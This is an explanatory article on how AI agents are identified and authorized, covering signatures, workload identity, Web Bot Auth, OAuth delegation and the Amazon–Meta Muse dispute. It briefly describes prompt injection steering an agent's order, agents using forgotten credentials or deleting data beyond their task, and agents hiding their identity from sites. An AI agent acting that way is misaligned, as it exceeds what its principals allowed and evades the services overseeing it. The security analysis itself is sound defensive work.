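# Technical interfaces for AI authorization: identity, signatures, expiry and verification in deployment

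## What has to be authorized, and who checks it?

AI authorization is the part of computer security that deals with what an AI system may do, on whose authority, and for how long. It borrows most of its tools from older work on passwords, certificates and access control, which engineers built for human users and for programs that behave the same way every time. It covers permission for an AI agent (software that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to carry out a task) to act for a person or an organization, and permission for somebody to run an AI model at all. A machine has to check these permissions before the agent acts or the model runs, often with no human watching.

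Suppose that on Monday an employee tells her company's AI purchasing agent to spend up to 500 euros on spare parts by Friday. The company's systems turn this instruction into a signed permission and give it to the agent. The agent uses a language model to decide what to do next, searches some catalogues, compares delivery times and chooses two bearings at 180 euros each. On Wednesday it sends a supplier an order for 360 euros, along with the permission. A machine at the supplier checks both. If they pass, the order goes into the supplier's ordinary sales system and the warehouse packs the bearings. If not, the agent gets a refusal, possibly with a reason.

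The company here is the principal, the person or organization on whose authority an agent acts. The employee only exercises authority the company gave her. The supplier is the relying party, the service that must decide whether to accept an agent's request. The machine that examines the order is a verification node. The permission is a credential, which is data that lets a relying party verify a claim about whoever holds it.

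### Four questions for the supplier

The supplier has never met the employee and can't look inside the agent, so it has to judge the order from a message sent over the internet. Before shipping, it needs to know which agent sent the message, who gave that agent authority, whether the authority covers this order, and whether that authority is still valid. These checks are separate because an order can fail any one of them and pass the rest.

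| What the supplier needs to know | An order that fails only here |
|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A stranger's program has copied the company's permission and presents it as its own |
| Who gave it authority? | The agent is genuine, but a trainee with no power to buy signed the permission |
| Does the authority cover this order? | The agent orders a laptop, or a pump for 640 euros |
| Is the authority still valid? | The order arrives on Saturday, or the company cancelled the permission on Tuesday |

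It can be hard to tell whether the authority covers the order. "Up to 500 euros" could mean each order or the whole week. If it means the whole week, somebody has to keep a running total, because the agent may have already spent 400 euros elsewhere and the supplier cannot tell that from the message.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test. Third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The signed permission includes either an expiry date or an address for checking whether it has been cancelled. Requiring a specific human user suits a holiday booking better than a business purchase, where the supplier mostly wants to know which company will pay.

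Security engineers sort these questions into authentication and authorization. South and colleagues define authentication as confirming an entity's identity, and authorization as determining what that identity may do. Finding out which agent sent the order is authentication, while comparing the order with the 500 euros and the Friday deadline is authorization. Finding out who gave the authority involves both, since the supplier has to confirm the company's identity and then decide whether the company's authorization is sufficient.

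Authentication does not replace the other checks. An agent's login on Monday is no evidence that its order on Wednesday falls within the limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organizations not to treat every request after a successful login as equally valid. This advice is in *Zero Trust Architecture*, its guide to running networks on the assumption that an attacker is already inside.

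If a user pastes credit card details into an agent's instructions and tells it to stay under 500 euros, the limit holds only as long as the model makes no mistakes and nobody tricks it. South and colleagues would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit itself, so that the limit still holds when the model goes wrong.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

Almost every scheme for answering the supplier's questions depends on the same few cryptographic techniques, and each proves less than people tend to assume.

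A key pair consists of two linked values that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Today's computers would take impractically long to work out the private key from the public one. But a key pair doesn't identify its owner, so anyone can generate one in a fraction of a second and claim it belongs to a well-known company's purchasing department.

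A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing 500 to 5000 in the permission gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. It doesn't show who wrote the file or whether the contents are true, and a forger who can replace both the file and the hash published beside it can still pass this check.

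A digital signature combines keys and hashes. In the usual scheme the signer hashes the message and feeds the result, with the private key, into a signing function:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(message))

The recipient already has the message, the signature and the public key, and runs a matching function:

Verify(public key, hash(message), signature) → valid or invalid

The answer is "valid" only if the signature came from the matching private key and the message has not changed at all since it was signed. NIST's *Digital Signatures* describes the same two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published in February 2023, adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, which is usually called non-repudiation. If the company later denies having ordered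 the bearings, the supplier can show the signature to a court.

A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not that the signer had any right to sign. A thief who has the key can produce equally valid signatures. A copy of Wednesday's order sent again on Thursday also passes verification, so the supplier needs something like a unique order number to catch duplicates. And if the agent holds the key and signs the order itself, the signature ties the order to the agent, not to any decision the employee made.

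Quantum computers are a more distant problem. NIST warns that they threaten the signature standards now in use, and in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two new standards designed to resist quantum attacks. The threat hardly matters for a permission that ends within days, but it matters more for a signed record that may be needed to settle a dispute in fifteen years.

A certificate attaches a name to a public key. It is a short signed document in which a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for such links, states that the key belongs to that name between two dates. The supplier checks the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which in practice the supplier, or whoever wrote its software, stored in advance. Every chain of signatures ends at a key that somebody decided to trust. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS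 (RATS) Architecture*, use the standard term for such a stored key, a trust anchor, and note that it comes with data limiting what its owner may vouch for.

If the certificate authority checked properly, the certificate shows that the key belongs to the named company, but not that the company is solvent or that its agent is authorized to buy anything. Certificates are also public, so anyone can present one. The agent therefore has to prove that it holds the matching private key, for instance by signing a random number that the supplier has just chosen.

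For the two bearings, the pieces could fit together like this:

1. The supplier checks the company's certificate against a trust anchor, and so obtains the company's public key.
2. With that key it checks the signature on the permission, which contains the agent's public key, the category "spare parts", the 500-euro limit and the Friday deadline.
3. With the agent's public key it checks the signature on the order.
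4. It compares the order with the permission: bearings, 360 euros, Wednesday.
5. It finds out whether the company has cancelled the permission in the meantime.

The signature checks take milliseconds, and their results are practically indisputable. The comparison is easier to dispute, because someone must first define "spare part" in a form that a program can apply, and the company and the supplier must interpret that definition the same way. South and colleagues judge formal permission languages good at listing resources, such as the folders an agent may read, but clumsy with open-ended tasks.

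### Who does the checking

"Verification node" is a general term for any machine that checks credentials or similar evidence before a request or computing job goes ahead. Standards use narrower terms and don't always use them in the same sense. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity opens with a warning that many of the terms in use "lack a single, consistent definition".

Access control separates making a decision from enforcing it. NIST's *Glossary* for zero trust defines a policy decision point, which applies the rules to reach a decision, and a policy enforcement point, which enforces it. A policy information point supplies the facts needed for the decision. At the supplier, the enforcement point would be the gateway that holds the agent's message back from the sales system. The decision point would be the program that applies the supplier's rules, and an information point might hold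 the list of cancelled permissions. All three could run on one computer.

The gateway's location matters as much as what it checks. NIST compares the arrangement to an airport, where everyone passes one security checkpoint and is then trusted throughout the boarding area. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so NIST wants the trusted area to be as small as possible. If the supplier checks agents only when they log in to its ordering portal, the whole portal becomes the trusted area, and an agent with permission to buy bearings may also be able to change the company's delivery address.

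Engineers who work on attestation, signed evidence from hardware about the software it is running, use the word "verifier" in another sense. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a verifier appraises evidence about a machine but does not grant access. It passes its result to the relying party, which applies its own rules before making a decision. One machine may perform both roles, which is probably why people confuse them. Birkholz and colleagues separate the roles because they treat trustworthiness as a quality of the other system and trust as a choice that somebody makes about it.

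### Permission to act and permission to deploy

The permissions discussed so far let an agent do something, which is separate from permission to run the model behind it. A deployment permit would be a signed statement that a specified AI system may run under stated conditions until a stated date. In the bearings example, the company signs the permission and the supplier checks it. The model's developer or a public authority might sign a deployment permit, and the check would have to happen where the model runs, perhaps in a data centre with no connection to the supplier.

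Neither permission implies the other. The purchasing agent could hold a valid authorization to spend 500 euros while running on a model whose permit lapsed last month, and a model with a valid permit could power an agent that nobody has authorized to buy anything. The supplier's questions also apply to the model's permit: which model is this, who permitted it, does the permit cover this use, and is it still in force?

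Similar machinery already exists for protecting trade secrets. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to stop customers from copying it. The manufacturer's server checks the protected part of the device before releasing the model or the key that decrypts it. The manufacturer wants this check to work, but a public authority using one to stop an unlicensed model from running might face an operator with a strong incentive to evade it.

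### Why agents strain the older systems

If a company uses a script to reorder one type of filter whenever stock falls below ten, it can list in advance every request the script will make and grant exactly those. It can't do the same for a purchasing agent that might replace the script. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, contrasts traditional software, which executes fixed instructions, with agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out their own sequence of actions. AWS sells services to people who build agents, but the contrast is hardly controversial.

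The usual rule for authorization is least privilege, which means granting only the rights a task needs. But on Monday nobody knows what finding a bearing will need. The agent might have to read the maintenance records or log in to a supplier the company has never used. If the company grants too few rights, the agent gets stuck. If it grants many, the agent may use unexpected tools or data in pursuit of its goal and do damage such as deleting whole datasets, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They add that even an agent with tight limits may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

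Agents can also start other agents. The purchasing agent might launch one helper to compare prices and another to place the order, so the supplier would receive the order from a program that the employee never instructed. Some of these helpers run for only a few minutes. A company that takes a day to open an account for a new employee can't register them by hand, and a credential issued for a year would stay valid for almost a year after the helper had stopped running.

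People get around all this by giving the agent their own passwords, which Fisher and Galluzzo call a common pattern. They give no figures but draw on public comments and talks with the industry. When the agent uses the employee's password, the supplier can't tell the two apart, and nobody can say afterwards which of them ordered the bearings. Asking her to approve every step doesn't solve the problem either, because after enough requests she will click "allow" without reading them.

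In February 2026, NIST asked the public about many of these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last only as long as the task. It also asked how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Another question was how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's approval, a link that is missing when an agent signs its own orders. Other questions covered prompt injection, where text in an agent's input causes it to follow someone other than its principal. NIST proposes to start from existing standards, including OAuth, a widely used way of granting an application limited access to an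 account.

More than 600 formal replies came in, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on the subject. Answers to a separate NIST request about securing agents are consistent with the paper's premise. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among them that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The companies it lists include Okta and Cloudflare, which sell identity and security products and would gain from new requirements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

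NIST has not yet turned the questions into instructions. Its cybersecurity centre plans a practice guide with worked examples, but the project is still listed as soliciting comments on its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI"). The paper does not discuss permission to deploy a model. The first phase covers only agents inside an enterprise, where one organization can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, and the purchasing agent is one of these to a supplier that has never dealt with the company before.

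## How does an agent prove which agent it is?

Most agents can't prove which agent they are. When a company wants its purchasing agent to use a supplier's portal, the quickest options are to give it an employee's password or an API key, a long string of characters that a service issues to a customer and accepts from any program that sends it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest lend them people's credentials. *IETF AIMS* (IAMDevBox) reports that of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools, 53% rely on fixed API keys and 8.5% use OAuth. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and companies don't necessarily run the published code, but the figures fit what Fisher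 and Galluzzo heard from the industry.

An API key identifies an account at most, not the agent using it. If five of the company's agents share the key, any of them could have sent the order, and so could a thief. Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST, point out that anyone who gets hold of such a key can use it, and that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A long-lived bearer token (a credential that works for whoever presents it) has the same defect, though it can at least carry some limits on its use.

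They want every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. A company can already do this for its own agents. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little control over which credentials a customer's agent presents. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents credentials bound to their users, but the work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one, which seems right because pasting a password takes five seconds.

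### An identity for a running program

Large data centres had a version of this problem before language-model agents existed. Thousands of programs there call one another, many of them run only briefly, and each has to identify the program calling it. Engineers call a running program a workload. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent is a workload that consults a language model, so existing methods for identifying workloads should work for agents too. They build on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which many companies already use. They also build on the work of WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

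The company first gives the agent an identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/purchasing/agent-7`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, roughly the area within which one authority issues identities, and `/purchasing/agent-7` identifies one program inside it. The agent gets exactly one identifier and keeps it for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it. The identifier alone doesn't prove which agent is using it, since any program can claim to be agent-7.

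An issuing service therefore checks the environment in which the agent is running. It can look at the machine, the cloud account, the software and its configuration, and the hardware can add signed evidence. The result may determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier goes into it and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular check, and their list of possible signals includes the operator's assertions. So one company could inspect hardware evidence while another relies on an administrator's statement, and the supplier couldn't tell from the identifiers which company had done which.

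If the agent passes, the service issues a certificate or signed token that links the identifier to a public key. SPIFFE also supplies a new key pair with each credential. The credential must have an expiry time, preferably a short one, and the service renews it automatically before it expires. The service can check the environment again at each renewal, so if somebody moves agent-7 to an unapproved machine, it may keep working until the next renewal, which should fail. Because this process is automatic, it also works for short-lived helper agents.

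In the last step, called proof of possession, the agent proves that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE doesn't guarantee this step, because one of its three credential formats is a short-lived bearer token. A company that says it uses SPIFFE therefore isn't necessarily protected against stolen credentials.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials. The program around the model holds the keys and does the signing. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore can't make the model reveal a key, but they might still make it order the wrong part, and the surrounding program would then sign that order with a valid key. Otsuka and colleagues make the same criticism of workload identity in general, which authenticates the container a program runs in but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

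### Proof by connection or by message

An agent can prove that it holds its private key when it opens a connection, or in every message. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, the server presents a certificate when a browser connects. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the matching private key. Once the purchasing agent, agent-7, has connected this way, the supplier can treat everything that arrives over the connection as coming from it.

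This works if the connection runs all the way from the agent to the ordering system, but often it doesn't. Many companies put a proxy in front of their systems to spread the load or filter out attacks. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts the order and forwards it over a second connection. The ordering system then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The proxy can attach a note naming the agent, but then the ordering system has to trust the proxy and make sure nobody else can send it such notes.

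An agent can sign parts of a request and put the signature in the headers, the labelled lines that come before a web message's content. Proxies can pass the signature along untouched. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes two ways to do this that the WIMSE group is developing. One is a proof token, a small signed statement sent along with the request. It names the intended recipient and contains an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity token. The other is a signature on the request itself, which, according to Kasselman and colleagues, has to cover the method (whether the request reads or submits something), the target, the identity token and a hash of the content.

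Unlike mutual TLS, a signature doesn't tie a message to the connection it arrived on, so the recipient has to use short lifetimes and unique numbers to guard against copies. A harmless proxy can also break a signature by rewriting a part of the message that the agent signed. Many companies use both methods. For the bearings order, it makes sense to use mutual TLS as far as the supplier's proxy, along with a signature that the ordering system can check without relying on the proxy.

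### A draft that is still moving

The text by Kasselman and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months at most and that the IETF says people should cite only as work in progress. It first appeared in March 2026, and the third revision followed on 6 July. The WIMSE group has since adopted it, and the draft's IETF page, last updated on 9 September, lists the July text as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for the whole set of functions from identifiers to monitoring. Adoption means that the group will work on the document, but doesn't make it a standard. The July version didn't aim to define any new protocol.

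IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 3 June, records plenty of support for the agent draft and some doubts. Yaron Sheffer was in favour but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He couldn't tell whether WIMSE's methods were enough by themselves or whether critical parts needed OAuth. Justin Richer, who chaired the meeting, asked when an agent looks like a workload, because he thought the draft should leave out cases where it doesn't. He also wanted the group to finish its existing documents first. The agent draft depends partly on other drafts, and IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts that month, only one of which had reached consensus in the group.

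Sources disagree about how much new machinery agents need. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, argues that the field has enough standards and that the problem is an "assembly gap". Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineers must design agent identity from first principles, because agents have no stable body or memory, can be copied freely and may respond differently to the same input. But they mainly object to stretching systems built for humans. SPIFFE was not built for humans, and they rate workload identity as ready for production. Kasselman and colleagues conclude that existing products mostly suffice, which seems right for the narrow job of recognising a running program. That conclusion also suits their employers, which include Okta, Ping Identity and AWS, all sellers of identity products or cloud services.

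### Agents that arrive as strangers

Workload identity assumes that the supplier has some reason to trust whoever issues identities for company.example. On the open web, the supplier usually has no such reason. PPC Land (2026) reports that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, based on data from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites.

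Websites have mostly recognised bots by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a program names itself, and by the internet (IP) address the request came from. Any program can copy the text. IP addresses are harder to fake, but agents often run on rented cloud machines, so an address may identify the cloud provider rather than the agent. An agent could instead agree on a secret with each website it visits, but this is impractical for an agent that might visit any website.

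Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace these methods with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a protocol that needs no earlier contact between the agent and the site. It uses RFC 9421, the IETF standard for signing selected parts of a web request. In simplified form, the purchasing agent would sign something like this:

```
site: supplier.example
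where to find my keys: agents.company.example
created: Wednesday 10:00
expires: Wednesday 10:05
key: hash of the public key
purpose: web-bot-auth
```

The supplier's machine reads the address the agent gives for its keys and fetches a list of public keys from a fixed location there. It picks the key whose hash matches the one in the request and verifies the signature. Then it stores the list so it doesn't have to fetch it for every request. The machine identifies the agent by the address of the key list, so the company can replace a key without changing the agent's identity, as long as it publishes the new key at the same address.

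The supplier has to look up the address and the key together. If it searched its stored keys by hash alone, an attacker could sign with a key from its own list while giving the company's address. The supplier would then find the attacker's key, verify the signature and blame the company. The company couldn't stop this by changing its keys, because the supplier wouldn't be checking the company's list. Fetching the lists also carries some risk, because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker might direct the supplier's machine to an internal system or an enormous file, so Meunier and Major recommend blocking private addresses and limiting the size and time of each fetch.

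The signature must cover the site's name or the full address of the request, but it does not have to cover the method or the content. If an agent signs only the minimum, anyone who observes its request for a catalogue page can attach the same signature to a different request to the same supplier, including an order, until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a purchase. An agent that places orders should also sign the method, the path and a hash of the content. Meunier and Major left the content hash optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring it would make every agent hold back content that it could otherwise send straight away.

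A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major acknowledge that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. A bad operator can abandon one address and set up another. The supplier can recognise a returning visitor and hold its past behaviour against it, which helps with rate limits and blocklists. But the supplier still doesn't know who will pay for the bearings.

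Adoption is uneven. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), from a company that sells website-analysis tools, rated the protocol in August as in early production and still niche on the open web. It listed OpenAI as signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore browser as signing by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. Google was experimenting with the protocol in March, according to Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* (2026), and NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that only some of Google's bot traffic carries signatures, so site owners still need the old checks. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, so the protocol at least has backing from companies that could spread it. The IETF's working group took over their text on 1 September 2026, according to the revision history in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*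 (2026).

### Amazon and Muse

Three weeks later, a dispute between Amazon and Meta showed how little technical identification can settle by itself. On 8 September, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, fill in forms and send emails. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon had begun blocking Muse on the night of 20 September. Shoppers who used Muse on Amazon saw pop-ups saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

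Amazon complained that Meta hadn't asked permission, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a customer told it to. In a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part. She compared them with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, where she said opting in is standard practice.

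Meta had already answered part of this in its launch announcement, saying that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Passwords are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, and purchases can be made with a single-use card. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that, according to Meta, Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and a second agent approves whatever Muse sends online.

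If Meta's description is accurate, Muse follows the rule that a language model shouldn't see credentials. That protects the customer from a model that leaks passwords, but Amazon still receives a login with the customer's password and has to guess whether a person or an agent sent it. Meta's answer and Amazon's complaint are about different risks, so both could be true.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their requests, and Muse doesn't send one, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The piece argues that the snippet is weak proof of identity because any program could send the same text. Amazon resorted to recognising Muse by its traffic patterns, a method the piece considers expensive and brittle. Web Bot Auth would be much harder to fake, and Amazon's own cloud business already sells a browser for agents that signs its requests.

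A signature wouldn't have ended the dispute, though. If Muse had signed every request, Amazon could have blocked it more easily and with fewer mistakes. Amazon sells its own shopping agents and stands to lose sales and advertising if rival agents send customers elsewhere, so it has commercial reasons to keep Muse out as well as the security reasons it gives. Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Meta had little to gain from making Muse easy to recognise at a shop that didn't want it. The opinion piece argues that a shared protocol would make cooperation easier than evasion, but that only holds if shops sometimes let in agents that identify themselves.

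The law doesn't yet settle whether agents must identify themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025, alleging that Perplexity had concealed its shopping agents after Amazon asked it to remove them. Digital Trends reports that a recent court ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, but that Amazon could still bring claims for breach of its terms of service.

### What does the identifier name?

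"Which agent is this?" sounds like one question, but an agent consists of several things that can change separately. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, which look like this for the purchasing agent:

| The identifier names | In the example | What the supplier still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained language model, recognisable by a hash of its files | Which of the many agents using that model sent the order |
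| The configured agent | The purchasing agent with its instructions and tools | Which of several running copies sent the order |
| The running copy | The process that sent Wednesday's order | Which instructions it was following, and what it will do next |
| The task | This week's permission to buy spare parts | Which program is using the permission |

Existing systems identify different things. SPIFFE identifies a workload, though a company can decide how finely to divide its workloads. Web Bot Auth identifies whoever controls the address of the key list, often the agent's provider. A site that receives a signed request from OpenAI's agent can attribute it to OpenAI's service, but the signature needn't show which customer sent the agent. Meunier and Major advise an operator with two agents to give them separate keys and key lists if it wants sites to tell them apart.

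These identifiers can stay the same when the agent changes. The company could switch agent-7 to a different language model and rewrite its instructions, and the supplier would still see the same name. Giving the agent a new name after every update would show that it had changed, but would break the continuity that permissions and reputations depend on. Instead, the credential could keep the name and record the model and configuration as attributes, which Kasselman and colleagues allow. The supplier would still need a reason to believe those attributes.

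Platforms that run many agents for each customer also need a way to avoid registering every agent with every service. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, proposes giving each agent an opaque identifier that is never reused, so an old log entry can't point to the wrong agent after the original is deleted. The service decides once to trust the customer's issuer on the platform, and can then recognise new agents without a separate registration.

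In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose a broader scheme that would attach an ID to an instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and let anyone dealing with that instance look up related information. They compare this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to what is known about other 747s. The supplier might use the ID to check whether the system has a safety certification, an investigator could use it after an incident, and someone could use it to find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent. Chan and colleagues think IDs matter most where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions or contact with real people.

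The proposal doesn't require choosing a single level, since an ID for the running instance can lead to records about the model and the company behind it. A signature can link an order to an ID, but it doesn't show that the records behind the ID are true. If the company that runs the agent also writes its safety record, it can write what it wants the supplier to believe. If another organization keeps the records, perhaps a national register, it needs access to the agents and a reason to report on them honestly.

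### Privacy and agents that don't sign

Sites can use an identifier that singles out one agent to track the person it works for. If someone's personal agent presents the same name to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a job site, the three can compare their logs and assemble a profile. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a key to a particular human and prefer keys that represent a role, a company or an automated service. They also suggest changing keys regularly to limit tracking, but this offers limited protection because sites are supposed to recognise the agent by the address of its key list, which stays the same.

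A shared identity protects people's privacy better. If a million customers' agents all sign as the same provider, a shop can't use the signature to tell them apart. It therefore can't single out a fraudster, and has to ask the provider for help or block all the provider's agents. Being traceable is a minor problem for the company ordering bearings, since it has to say who it is anyway. An agent looking up symptoms for its user has no such reason to be traceable, and Web Bot Auth doesn't provide a way to prove that an agent is legitimate while keeping it anonymous.

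Agents can also leave their requests unsigned. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and they warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a bot, a human or somebody trying to hide. Most web requests carry no signature, so an agent that runs in an ordinary browser and uses its owner's password can avoid the system entirely.

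How much this matters depends on whom a service has to let in. The parts supplier could refuse every unsigned order sent to its agent interface, because its business customers can arrange to sign and people can still order by phone or through the website. Amazon can't refuse every unsigned visitor, because almost none of its human customers sign their requests. A shop like Amazon can offer agents incentives to identify themselves, such as faster access or fewer checks, but an agent that expects to be turned away if it does so has good reason to keep looking like a person.

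## How does a person pass limited authority to an agent?

When an agent logs in with an employee's password, the system treats it as her. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation and contrast it with delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts on her behalf.

An agent that impersonates its user can still have limited authority. For example, a service could issue a token that names only the employee, covers only spare parts and expires on Friday. If the agent then orders the wrong pump, the supplier's log shows that the employee ordered it. With delegation, the log shows both the employee and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because agents that pass for their users leave gaps in accountability. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which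 maintains a widely used login standard.

### Request, consent, token, use

OAuth is older than today's agents. IESG's *WG Review* (2026), a proposed charter for the IETF group that maintains OAuth, gives the example of a photo-sharing site that uses OAuth to let a printing website fetch a user's private pictures. The printing website never gets the user's password or control of the whole account.

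For the purchasing agent, assume the employee has an account with the supplier. The supplier runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and an ordering system, which accepts them.

1. **Request.** The agent's program sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, along with the program's client ID and the scope it wants, `parts.order`. It also sends a hash of a random secret, which it keeps to itself.
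2. **Consent.** She logs in on the supplier's own page, so the agent never handles her password. The page shows her which program wants access and to what, and she approves.
3. **Token.** The authorization server sends a one-time code back through her browser. The program exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts only the code can't do this.
4. **Use.** On Wednesday the program sends the token with the order for two bearings. The ordering system checks the token before it accepts the order.

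The token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text with labelled fields. Decoded, one for the purchasing agent could contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.supplier.example",
  "sub":   "employee-42@company.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/purchasing/agent-7" },
  "aud":   "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "parts.order",
  "exp":   1791590400
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the server that signed the token. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token, so another supplier would reject it. The scope lists what the token allows. The expiry time, written as seconds since the start of 1970, is the end of Friday, 9 October 2026, UTC.

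Many OAuth tokens have no actor field and identify only the application, by its client ID. Hardt (2026) objects in the proposed *AAuth Protocol* that every copy of an application shares the same client ID, so a service can't block one compromised copy without blocking the others.

The token also doesn't contain the 500-euro limit, because a scope such as `parts.order` is only a short string with no room for an amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details, so the token could include fields for the maximum total and the currency. But the agent's program and the supplier have to agree on those fields first. Hardt thinks this is workable for one service but unmanageable across thousands. That seems right for a purchasing agent, since one supplier's limit may apply to each order and another's to the whole week.

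### A chain of three agents

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent to choose the bearings, and the sourcing agent asks an ordering agent to buy them. The supplier hears only from the ordering agent. If the agents passed along the purchasing agent's token, the sourcing and ordering agents would each hold a credential meant for another agent, and the supplier couldn't tell the three apart.

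With token exchange, an agent trades the token it received for a new one. The sourcing agent sends an authorization server the token from the purchasing agent, a credential of its own, the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. The server checks both credentials and applies its policy before it issues anything. The ordering agent then repeats the process to get a token for the supplier. If all three use a server that the supplier trusts, and the server records every step, the final token could contain:

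```
{
  "sub":   "employee-42@company.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "ordering-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "sourcing-agent",
                      "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } } },
  "aud":   "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "parts.order",
  "exp":   1791590400
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the first. For access decisions, the standard requires the supplier to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only".

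Suppose the supplier learns that somebody has hacked the sourcing agent, and then receives this token, which names the sourcing agent. Under the standard, the supplier can record the sourcing agent's involvement but can't refuse the order because of it. It could block the ordering agent or the employee instead, but that would also stop orders that didn't come through the sourcing agent. The authorization server is better placed to act, because it can refuse the sourcing agent's exchange before the ordering agent gets involved.

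This rule makes some sense because the earlier actors don't have to sign anything. The authorization server signs the finished token, so the supplier has to trust that the server recorded the chain correctly. Hardt goes further and leaves the chain out of his protocol, arguing that a service can't judge agents two steps away because it has no relationship with them. That is true of agents it doesn't know, but a supplier can judge an agent it already knows is compromised.

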